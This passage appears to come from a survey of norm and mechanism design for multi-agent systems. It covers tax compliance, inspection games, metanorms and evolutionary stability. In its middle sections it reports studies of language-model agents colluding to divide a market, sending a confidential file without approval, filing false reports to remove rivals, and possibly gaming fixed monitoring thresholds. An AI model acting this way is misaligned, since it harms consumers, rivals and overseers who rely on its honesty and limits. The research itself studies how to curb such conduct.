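With a fine of 3, each agent's payoff depends only on what the other does, so neither can gain by switching and all four outcomes are equilibria. Alignment with prosperity is 1 if both cooperate, 0 if one does and −1 if neither does. The optimist scores this fine at 1 and has no reason to raise it. The pessimist scores it at −1 and wants a higher fine. Any fine above 3 makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. But there is no smallest number above 3, so a pessimist who also wants the lowest possible fine has no exact solution and must add a margin, for example by setting the fine at 3.01. A larger margin is probably wise, because the designer may have slightly underestimated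 what agents gain by defecting.

Optimism has one theoretical advantage, because an optimistic leader never does worse by committing than by moving simultaneously. It can commit to its strategy from the best simultaneous equilibrium, and the followers' strategies from that equilibrium will still be an equilibrium among themselves. A pessimistic leader has no such guarantee, because the followers may have other equilibria.

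A small margin closes the gap only when a tie causes it. Suppose again that the fine takes everything a defector earned in the round, but let the designer choose the probability of detection p. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 9(1 − p) and cooperating brings 6, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once p reaches one third. Against a defector, defecting brings 3(1 − p) and cooperating brings 0, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every p. The optimist therefore needs to check only a third of the time, but the pessimist can't rule out mutual defection by checking more often and would have to add a different norm, such as a reward for cooperating with a defector.

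A designer can also take a position between assuming the best equilibrium and assuming the worst. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that agents who learn independently, with some noise, select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoffs. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant choice is the one an agent would make if it thought the other equally likely to do either. Under that belief, cooperating brings 3 on average and defecting brings 6(1 − p), so cooperation is risk-dominant if p is above one half. A designer who expects noisy learners could aim for that level of detection. It is higher than the one third required when assuming the best equilibrium, and it relies on a prediction about learning, whereas a designer who assumes the worst would want a guarantee.

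### A compliance constraint for the tax search

In the tax model, the compliance condition r_j ≤ catch × min(1, r_j + fine) already solves the lower level for risk-neutral agents who look one step ahead, if the fine is a share of wealth. The designer can add it to the search as a constraint, one for each segment j. Solving it for the tax rate gives a ceiling:

r_j ≤ catch × min(1, fine / (1 − catch))

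If the fine is at least 1 − catch, the ceiling is the probability of detection, and raising the fine further has no effect. The fine is that high in all three published optima, so each system can tax a segment at no more than its own detection rate. Only the equality norms stay under their ceiling in every segment. Under those norms, the designer could reduce the fine from 61% to 45% and everyone would still pay.

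If the fine is a share of the tax owed, none of the three passes, and even the harshest enforcement the model allows only makes agents indifferent, provided that no rate exceeds 50%. So only an optimistic designer, not a pessimistic one, still has tax systems to choose from.

The constraint is easy to build in. Montes and Sierra's genetic algorithm already adjusts its candidates so that the shares of the common fund add up to 100%. It could also draw the detection rate and the fine first, then draw each tax rate between zero and the ceiling.

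The constrained search is narrower than the two-level problem, which also allows norms that some agents break. For equality, it probably finds a norm almost as good. An agent who evades a tax above the ceiling loses, on average, at most the detection rate times its wealth. The designer could raise about the same amount by taxing at the ceiling, without ruining some agents and sparing others at random. The effect on fairness is less clear, because the fairness score is undefined when nobody evades. To avoid this, the designer could keep the ten stubborn evaders and apply the constraint only to the other 190 agents. The best score would then presumably be below 0.93, the highest the unconstrained search found, but finding out how far below would take a new simulation.

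### Followers who learn

In larger games, nobody can solve the lower level by hand, and often computers can't solve it. Researchers then fill the simulation with agents that learn, and let the rules and the agents improve together. This is unstable if done naively. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that when the designer and the agents learn at similar speeds, the rules suit the agents' past behaviour rather than their present behaviour. The standard fix is a nested loop, in which agents adapt quickly to one set of rules in the inner loop and the designer changes the rules slowly in the outer loop, after seeing many batches of new agents adapt.

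An early example is *The AI Economist* (2020). Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay income tax, while a neural network sets the tax schedule to promote both equality and productivity. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the workers first trained under random taxes, and the network began setting taxes only afterwards. A bonus for randomness kept its schedules varied, so the workers learned to respond to many different rates. In a simple one-period economy, where economists can calculate the best taxes, the learned schedule matched the theory to within statistical noise. In the larger simulated economy, it improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a prominent formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

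The workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one tax period to another. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the learned schedule as taking more than 50% at every income level and up to 80% at low incomes. Because the rates were highest at low incomes, workers could reduce their total tax by earning unevenly across periods. For example, the tax might be 80% on the first 10 units earned in a period and 50% on the rest. A worker who earns 10 in each of two periods would then pay 16 in total, but one who earns 20 in the first period and nothing in the second would pay 13.

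*The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the work, reports that the learned taxes still did better than the alternatives despite such gaming. The two-level search can allow for evasive behaviour only if the simulated agents can discover it. Agents in the tax model of Montes and Sierra, for instance, can't hide wealth or give some away to drop into a segment with a lower rate, though a real taxpayer just above the threshold for the 72% rate would have an incentive to do so.

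The designer doesn't have to wait for the inner loop to finish. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, had a planning agent look one learning step ahead. Let θ_i stand for agent i's strategy, which here is just a number that sets its probability of cooperating. In its next step, the agent changes θ_i by an amount Δθ_i in whatever direction raises its own payoff, including any rewards and fines from the planner. If V is the total payoff of all agents, then after that step it is approximately

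V + Σ_i Δθ_i · ∂V/∂θ_i.

The planner can influence only the agents' learning updates, Δθ_i, so it adjusts its rewards and fines to push each update in the direction that increases the total.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent always gains 1 by defecting. The learners ended up cooperating with each other 0.004% of the time without the planner and 98.7% of the time with it. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing defection once defection was rare enough that punishing it took less intervention. When the planner was switched off and the agents kept learning, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even without a planner, mutual cooperation stayed above 99% after the planner was switched off. A temporary incentive can therefore move agents from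 a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it can't keep them at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. The confiscation game above resembles the Stag Hunt once the detection rate exceeds one third, so a temporary reward for cooperating might be all the pessimist needs to add.

The method depends on knowing a lot about the agents. When the planner had to estimate the effects of its incentives from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61%. In its basic form, the planner needs access to the agents' internal parameters, which agents may have an incentive to conceal, as Baumann and colleagues observe.

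### Where the search gets stuck

Wei and colleagues study a related problem, in which a leader pays followers extra for certain actions and wants to influence them at a low cost. To avoid nested loops, Wei and colleagues treat the followers' strategies as if the leader chose them, provided that the followers' total payoff is as high as it would be if each of them played a best response. If there are several best responses, the leader picks the one it prefers, so the solution is the optimistic one. An algorithm then adjusts payments and strategies together in small steps, and it is proven to approach a stationary point, meaning a solution that no small adjustment improves.

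The proof assumes that no follower's actions affect another follower's situation. This fits the one-step decision to pay or evade a tax, but it excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma and most problems that require norms. The algorithm also requires the leader to know each follower's decision problem.

Even when the assumptions hold, a stationary point can be a bad solution. In an example from the paper, two followers each have a favourite destination, and the leader wants each to go to the other's. The first will switch for a payment of 1 and the second for 2. The leader values one switch at 5 and both together at 6.

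| Payments to the two followers | Value to the leader, minus payments |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. A leader who starts with no payments and tries a small one finds that the payment costs money and changes nothing, so the leader goes back to paying nothing and never discovers that a payment of 1 is worth 4. Fines have the same problem, because a fine that is slightly too small deters nobody.

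Wei and colleagues observed the effect in an experiment with two simulated robots on a grid. They ran the algorithm from three starting points, each with payments of 2 per robot. When the robots' initial strategies were their true best responses to those payments, the leader ended with a net value of 0.07. When the initial strategies were the ones the leader most preferred, it ended with 8.94, and the robots' final strategies were still best responses to the final payments. From the third starting point, the leader ended with 1.75. A guarantee of convergence is therefore weak evidence that the norms are good. The designer should run the search from many starting points or use a method that makes large jumps, such as the genetic algorithm, though neither approach proves that the result is the best possible.

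### Followers who hide what they want

The methods so far also require knowing the followers' preferences, or having simulated agents that share them. Vasileiou and colleagues study a planner who has to learn the preferences from how agents respond. Suppose a household would ideally use 10 units of electricity a day, and its discomfort from using x units is (x − 10)²/2. The planner wants it to use 6. If the planner charges 4 for each unit above 6 and refunds 4 for each unit below, the household will choose exactly 6, because at that point it values a little more or less electricity at 4 per unit. At 6 units, it pays and receives nothing. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that linear charges of this kind are the gentlest that work among convex charges that depend only on an agent's own action.

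The planner can't set the right charge without knowing the household's ideal, so the method alternates between test charges, which reveal preferences, and the charges that seem best on current estimates. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. The cumulative regret, or total squared shortfall compared with a planner who knew the preferences from the start, grows no faster than √t · log t, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

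These strong results depend on restrictive assumptions. The planner must know the general form of the agents' costs, and every set of charges must lead to a unique equilibrium, so it makes no difference whether the planner is optimistic or pessimistic about which equilibrium the agents will reach. The model puts no limit on what agents can pay, whereas a taxpayer can't lose more than it owns. The agents also respond to each round's charges without considering later rounds.

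An agent that looks ahead may do better by misleading the planner. Suppose the planner tests the household once, with a charge of 1 per unit, and then fixes the charge for good. An honest household uses 9 units in the test, and the planner correctly infers an ideal of 10. A household that pretends its ideal is 6 uses 5 units in the test, and the planner concludes that no charge is necessary. The household's costs, including discomfort and charges, are as follows:

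| | Test round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest household | 3.5 | 8 |
| Household that pretends | 11.5 | 0 |

The pretence costs the household 8 once and saves it 8 in every later round, when it uses 10 units instead of 6. A planner who kept learning would notice this and raise the charge, but once the rules responded to behaviour, the household could use every choice to influence the next charge. Committing to the rules protects agents from changes made after they have acted, but makes it harder for the designer to correct for agents who misrepresented themselves at the start.

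Tacchetti and colleagues raise the same concern about mechanisms that designers train on human data: participants who know how their behaviour will be used may try to sway the final rules. The redistribution project they describe had some protection against this because it tested each new rule on new people, and players who don't expect to play under the next rule have little reason to distort it. A government can't replace its taxpayers between reforms, but it can at least base common rules on pooled data. One household among thousands barely changes an average, so it has little to gain from misrepresenting itself, but it would have a strong reason to do so if its charge were tailored to its own behaviour.

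## Who detects and punishes violations

So far, the chance of detection has been a number in the rules, such as the 44% catch rate in the tax model's equality norms. But if the enforcer checking for violations also follows its own interest, the designer can't simply set that chance, because it depends on what the enforcer expects to find.

### The inspection game

In the inspection game, an agent chooses whether to violate a norm, and an inspector chooses at the same time whether to check. An agent who violates the norm gains g but loses F if the inspector checks, where F is larger than g. Checking lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and catching a violator raises it by b, which is larger than c. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

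| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | g − F, b − c | g, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the agent complies, the inspector saves money by not checking, and the agent then gains by violating. That gives the inspector a reason to check, and the agent a reason to comply again. In the only equilibrium both randomise, each at exactly the rate that leaves the other with no preference. If the inspector checks with probability q, violating brings the agent g − qF on average, and complying brings 0. If the agent violates with probability s, checking brings the inspector sb − c, and not checking brings 0. Setting each pair equal gives

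q = g / F and s = c / b.

The fine appears only in the formula for inspections. Suppose g is 5, F is 25, c is 5 and b is 10. The inspector then checks 20% of the time and the agent violates half the time. If the designer doubles the fine to 50, inspections fall to 10% and the agent still violates half the time. To reduce violations, the designer has to change the inspector's payoffs. If a check cost 1 instead of 5, violations would fall to 10%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

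The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) used the result against the standard economic account of crime, which assumes that the chance of detection is fixed and that heavier penalties therefore deter crime. He concluded that under a wide range of conditions the severity of the penalty has no effect on crime in equilibrium. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), he reached the same conclusion with two more models, one in which police and public each lack information about the other, and one with more than two strategies.

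The argument applies to the tax model. Under the equality norms, every self-interested agent pays if the fine is a share of wealth. But an inspector who gains only from catching evaders would have nobody to catch and would stop checking. For the segment taxed at 35%, with a fine of 61%, the equilibrium inspection rate is 0.35 / 0.96, or about 36%. A share c/b of those agents would evade, and small changes to the tax or the fine would not change that share. The system's alignment would then depend on the inspector's costs and rewards, which the model leaves out.

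### How far the result holds

The result applies only when the fine F exceeds the gain g. If F is below g, agents gain more than they lose by violating even when the inspector always checks, so every agent violates. Raising the fine past g therefore reduces violations from 100% to c/b, but raising it further does not reduce them any more.

It also assumes that the designer can change one payoff without affecting the others. The working paper *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* argues that the payoffs are not independent, and that this matters especially for tax evasion. For example, if a tax authority keeps the fines it collects, b equals F and the violation rate is c/F, so doubling the fine halves the violation rate. The paper also questions whether mixed strategies describe how rational players act. In equilibrium, the agent does equally well by violating or complying,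 so it has no reason of its own to violate at the rate that keeps the inspector indifferent.

Experiments give the theory partial support. Rauhut (2009) introduced a laboratory test of the prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*. Rauhut and Junker (2009) then ran one with 196 people, described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Each participant played 30 rounds as a potential thief or an inspector. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for each check and gained 10 for each catch. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the heavier punishment should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%.

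When fines rose, inspectors checked less, but the drop was smaller than the theory predicts, so theft became unprofitable on average and people stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people reason strategically only to a limited extent. If that is right, the deterrence condition with a fixed chance of detection overstates the effect of a heavier fine, because enforcers check less in response, while the inspection game understates it.

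### Inspectors who commit

An inspector can avoid this equilibrium by committing in advance to a checking rate. With the numbers above, the agent complies if it knows that the inspector will check 21% of the time, just over g/F. The violation rate falls from one half to zero, with no change in the fine or the cost of checking. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, describe such leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. It is also easy to automate, since a designer can publish a program that selects cases at random at a fixed rate.

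However, the power to commit has to belong to someone who wants fewer violations. An inspector whose only income is rewards for catches would spend 1.05 per round on checks at a rate of 21% and never catch anyone. This inspector would do better to announce a rate of 19%, because the agent would then always violate and the inspector would earn 0.95 per round. In the equilibrium without commitment, the inspector earns nothing on average.

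Commitment also deters violations only while the inspector can still inspect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an inspectee who can count the visits. In the smallest case there are two days and one inspection, and the inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability one third. If the inspector commits to this probability, or to a very slightly higher one, the inspectee does best to wait. With probability one third the inspection is gone after the first day, and the inspectee can safely violate on the second. The paper shows more generally that a committed inspector secures legal behaviour while inspections remain.

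A designer who delegates the checking may be unable to tell whether the monitor has kept the commitment. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor catches. Suppose that agents' gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that the fine is 10. If the monitor checks 20% of agents, 80% of them offend and the monitor catches 16%. If the monitor checks 80%, only 20% offend, and the monitor again catches 16%. The authority can't distinguish the two cases, so a monitor who dislikes the work will check only 20%.

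The number of catches peaks when the monitor checks half of the agents, and the authority can't obtain more checking than that by demanding more catches. With a fine of 20, the peak moves down to a quarter of agents. Half of all agents offend at the peak in both cases, so the heavier fine doesn't reduce offending. The paper finds that a higher expected punishment can even weaken deterrence. If the monitor strongly wants to curb crime, the authority can instead obtain only high levels of checking.

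### Punishing those who fail to punish

Many groups have no official inspector, so the members have to punish one another. Punishing is a burden on the punisher, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else, so each member would rather leave it to others. This is called the second-order problem of enforcement.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled the enforcement of norms in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his norms game, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting at the others' expense. If another agent sees this and punishes the defector, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. If the chance of being seen is one half and observers always punish, the defector's expected loss of 4.5 points outweighs the gain. But punishing can't undo the defection, so an observer who punished would lose 2 points and gain nothing. A self-interested observer therefore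 doesn't punish, and the first agent, foreseeing this, defects.

Axelrod's remedy is a metanorm, a norm that tells agents to punish those who fail to punish. A third agent that sees the observer fail to punish can impose the same loss of 9 on the observer, and the punisher again loses 2. If the third agent sees half of these failures and always punishes the ones it sees, the observer loses 4.5 on average by not punishing and only 2 by punishing, so it punishes and the first agent complies.

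The third agent, however, has the same problem the observer had. Punishing lowers its payoff by 2, and no one checks whether it punishes. A self-interested third agent therefore does nothing. Expecting this, the observer also does nothing, and the first agent, expecting that, defects. Adding a fourth agent to watch the third would only give the fourth the same problem.

Axelrod's simulated agents avoid this problem because they don't calculate this way. Each has a single trait, vengefulness, that sets how readily it punishes both defectors and those who let defectors off, so an agent inclined to enforce the norm also enforces the metanorm. Whether this trait can survive in a population depends on how agents with it fare compared with those without it. Self-interested agents can also sustain punishment if they meet repeatedly with no known last round, because then there is no final enforcer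 whom nobody watches. A software designer has the simpler option of giving the last level of enforcement to a program with no payoffs of its own.

### A program that fines colluding firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program in a market where language models ran two competing firms, each prompted to maximise its long-run profit. The market had two products and followed the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price of each product falls as total output rises. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices and quantities, and they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making only one of the products.

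The experiment replicates an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), whose figures can be used to calculate what was at stake. The price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm makes one product at a unit cost of 40 and the other at 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The last column assumes that both firms adopt a lopsided split that Lin and colleagues often observed.

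| | Cournot–Nash equilibrium | Full division | Lopsided split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output, cheaper and dearer product | 47 and 27 | 60 and 0 | 80 and 5 |
| Price of each product | 63 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Profit per firm and round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,438 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 0.54 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Specialisation (CV) | 0.27 | 1 | 0.88 |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each exceeded its value in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, as a proportion of that value, and sorted the runs into five tiers:

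| Tier | CV excess | HHI excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | none | and none |
| 1, mild | any | or any |
| 2, moderate | above 25% | or above 15% |
| 3, strong | above 75% | or above 50% |
| 4, severe | above 150% | or above 80% |

Somewhat lower values also count as strong or severe if both measures are high. Full division has excesses of 267% and 86%, so it is severe.

The study compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, each prompt included a notice that prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. In the third, a program checked the public record each round for high concentration, specialisation, synchronised changes and suspiciously stable output. It first warned offenders, then fined them 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, and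 it temporarily suspended persistent offenders from the market. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying. The rules were fixed in a public file before each run, and each firm received a notice every round of its own status and its rival's.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each regime had 90 runs.

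| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

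The sanctions clearly changed the market's structure, but it is less clear that they protected consumers. The lopsided split in the earlier table counts as severe, yet its price is lower and the firms earn slightly less than in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Total profits fell from about 79,800 without rules to 66,800 with sanctions, but the fines may account for part of that drop. The program also monitored the same two quantities that the researchers used to score the outcome, so a firm that learned to keep them low would score well even if it raised prices another way, by restricting output of both products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

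Another weakness of the comparison with the written prohibition is that the notices in the sanctions regime also advised firms to diversify across products and updated them each round on their progress. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from this advice and feedback rather than from the fines. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

Telling agents about a rule can change their behaviour even when enforcement stays the same. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents requested shares of a limited pool of computing power, and a program cut any request above 30 units to 30, whether or not the agents knew the limit. When they knew it, more of the agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30. The count rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 for agents told to serve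 themselves, and from 2 to 16 for agents told to maximise total welfare.

The same study shows that written rules can work. A planning model had to hand a confidential file to a specialist, and was not allowed to send it to an outside organisation without approval. With no rule in the prompt, the model broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief rule reduced the number to 27, and a detailed one to 0. One likely reason the rules worked better here than in the Cournot market is that the model lost less by obeying. The forbidden route earned 10 points, and asking for approval first still earned 9. In the Cournot market, a firm that stops dividing the market gives up about a fifth of its profit.

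### Agents who report one another

A program can compute market shares from public data, but deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive takes judgement, and checking every action takes a lot of resources. Ye and Steinhardt therefore had agents report one another. In one environment, marketing agents write posts and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and a small panel picks the winner. In the third, fishers share a lake whose stock regrows. The researchers trained or prompted half of the agents to behave well. To make the other half behave badly, they either trained them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or prompted them to win at all costs. Some versions of the prompt also included hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

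In the simplest mechanism, any report removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. The reporter loses nothing, and removing a rival leaves more votes for everyone else, so a self-interested marketing agent has a reason to report its rivals whether or not they broke a norm. Bad agents, including those whose training had nothing to do with reporting, did file many false reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

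In the fishing environment, the specially trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those who take too much from the shared stock. This explanation seems incomplete, because fishers would also benefit from false reports. Twenty fishers who each took the maximum of 100 fish would exhaust the lake in two rounds, while two fishers could each take that many every round. A ruthless fisher would therefore report nearly everyone. The bad agents created by prompting came close to doing so, and their false reports removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

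Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the mechanism more robust. In Checked, a small language model examines each report and removes the accused only if it confirms a violation. This filters out many false reports, but a liar can try again in the next round without penalty. Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter when the model does not confirm the violation. That deters liars, but it also removes honest agents who made a mistake or whose accurate report the model wrongly rejected.

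RepVote gives each agent a reputation instead. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the agent's reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker steps in only when the score reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with one rejected report has a reputation of 1/2 and needs a supporting report from another agent. The weakness is that accurate reports can offset false ones, so an agent with two confirmed reports for every rejected one stays at 2/3 indefinitely.

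EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 · (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Under EscRepVote, one rejected report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one rejection, 18 after two and 36 after three. An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote and still end with a reputation of at least 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

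The researchers tested each mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. The score compares how quickly a mechanism removes violators with how quickly it removes compliant agents. Random removal would score 1.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
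| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

No mechanism did best in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and had the best worst-case result, so it is the natural choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect. Backfire did best against agents who lied constantly, since each lie put the liar at risk. The exact scores are uncertain. For example, with marketing agents trained to be bad, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight repetitions but 3.40 in a separate analysis with four.

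Backfire and the reputation mechanisms in effect enforce a metanorm against false accusation, but none of them enforces Axelrod's metanorm, because an agent who sees a violation and stays silent loses nothing. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring agents to review a randomly chosen peer occasionally, or paying a small bonus for accurate reports. A bonus would bring back the problem of the inspector who profits from violations.

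### Equilibrium behaviour or trained habits

Neither experiment tested whether an agent could have done better by changing its strategy, so neither shows that the behaviour was in equilibrium.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret compliance in their market as a best response to the sanctions. The incentives were probably strong enough to make it one. On the figures used above, dividing the market earns a firm an extra 356 per round, and the lowest fine, 35%, takes 630. That fine would deter a firm that expected to pay it in more than 57% of rounds, and the highest fine would deter a firm that expected to pay it in more than 20%. But firms that had worked this out would rarely have been fined, and the program issued 427 fines and sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. Almost a quarter of runs still ended in strong or severe collusion. More likely, the firms adjusted after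 being punished, and some did not adjust enough.

The reporting experiments give mixed evidence on whether agents respond to incentives. The trained bad agents lied where any rival's removal would help them and mostly told the truth in the fishery, which suggests some response. But the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents, even though removing one of 16 rivals should help an agent more than removing one of 64. The rate did rise when the researchers doubled the harmful training data from 10,000 examples to 20,000, although the payoffs were the same. The good agents passed up lies that would have benefited them, so their honesty came from training or prompting and not from the mechanism.

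The reputation mechanisms also seem to work mainly by filtering reports, not by deterring lies. Agents saw a list of removed agents but received no direct feedback on which reports the checker had confirmed, so a liar had little chance to learn that its reputation was falling. The mathematical guarantees are similarly limited because they assume that an agent's share of false reports settles at a fixed level.

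These results are more informative for a designer than a simulation with fixed behaviour, because the models could react to the rules within a run. But nobody retrained the models against the mechanism they faced. Agents trained for many rounds under EscRepVote might learn which false reports the small checker tends to believe, and those reports would both remove rivals and raise the liar's reputation.

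## Norms in populations that learn and evolve

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to change its strategy. A designer can't tell from this how a population reaches an equilibrium, which matters when a game has several. The definition also leaves open what happens if a few agents depart from a norm together, by mistake or as an experiment. Those agents might return to the norm, or others might join them.

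Evolutionary game theory covers both questions. Biologists developed it to explain how animals compete. It assumes that agents repeatedly meet at random, that each follows a fixed strategy, and that strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Strategies spread among animals through reproduction, and can spread among software agents through imitation or because operators copy the programs that do well.

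### Evolutionary stability

Let ρ(n, m) be the average payoff of an agent that follows norm n when it meets one that follows norm m. Norm n is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative norm m, either

ρ(n, n) > ρ(m, n),

or

ρ(n, n) = ρ(m, n) and ρ(n, m) > ρ(m, m).

When nearly everyone follows n, almost every encounter is with a follower of n, so the payoffs in those encounters determine whether n or m does better. If those payoffs are equal, the payoffs in the rare encounters with followers of m determine it. For n to be a Nash equilibrium, ρ(n, n) only has to be at least as large as ρ(m, n). Every evolutionarily stable norm is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable.

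*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* illustrates the difference with a traffic game. Two cars approach a junction, one on the other's left. A car gets 1 for driving on safely, 0.7 for stopping and 0 for crashing. Each driver follows one of two norms, giving way to the right or to the left, and is equally likely to be on either side. Two drivers with the same norm average 0.85, because one stops and the other drives on. If their norms differ, they either both stop or both go and crash, so each averages 0.35.

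| | Meets a driver who gives way to the right | Meets a driver who gives way to the left |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives way to the right** | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| **Gives way to the left** | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Both norms are evolutionarily stable. If every driver instead picks a norm at random with equal probability, everyone averages 0.6 and no driver gains by switching, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It isn't evolutionarily stable, though. A small group that always gives way to the right also averages 0.6 against the others, but its members get 0.85 when they meet each other, so the group grows.

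A formula called the replicator dynamics describes how the shares change. If F(n) is the share of agents that follow n, f(n) is their average payoff in the current population (their fitness), and f̄ is the average payoff of all agents, the next generation's share is

F(n) · f(n) / f̄.

If 60% of drivers give way to the right, their average payoff is 0.65 and the other drivers' is 0.55. The average across all drivers is 0.61, so the share who give way to the right rises to 0.6 × 0.65 / 0.61, or about 64%. Every driver eventually adopts whichever norm starts with a majority.

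Evolutionary stability guarantees only that a norm survives small disturbances, and it assumes that dissenters switch back once they see they are doing worse. Dissenters who refuse to switch are a greater threat to the norm. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how committed minorities of language model agents can overturn an established convention.

### Letting norms compete in a traffic simulator

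Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, turn this process into a design method. The designer doesn't have to list the situations that need a norm, but has to supply a simulation and a way of recognising conflicts such as collisions. The program then works as follows:

1. It runs the simulation and watches for conflicts. When two cars collide, it goes back one step and records what each driver could see and what each did. It stores this situation as a game, with a role for each driver who could have seen the danger.
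2. It creates every norm that forbids the harmful action to none, some or all of the roles. At the junction, these are never giving way, giving way to the right, giving way to the left, and always giving way. It hands them out to equal shares of the agents.
3. It records the rewards that agents get under each combination of norms. From these averages and the current shares, it estimates each norm's fitness.
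4. It updates the shares with the replicator formula and starts a new simulation, discarding the old rewards because they reflect the old mix of norms. It stops when a single norm has taken over in every game and the shares no longer change.

The program estimates payoffs by simulation because the games affect one another. A car that gives way at a junction may be hit by a car behind that doesn't keep its distance. In an example from the paper, this happens in one of three encounters, so the car that gives way earns an average of 0.66 instead of 1. As more drivers adopt a norm of keeping their distance, giving way becomes safer and the two norms spread together, which a designer would miss by studying the junction alone.

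*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the work, reports experiments on two crossing roads in a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Each driver sees only the four squares nearest the front of the car. In 1,000 runs with the payoffs above, the population settled after an average of 54 rounds of 200 steps each. The program found 64 games of four types:

| Situation | Games | Norms adopted |
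|---|---|---|
| One of two cars should stop | 12 | Give way to the right in 49% of cases, to the left in 51% |
| Both cars should stop | 7 | Always give way in 100% |
| The car in front may stop | 40 | Stop to keep a distance in 90%, drive on in 10% |
| The car in front is stuck in a queue | 5 | Stop in 100% |

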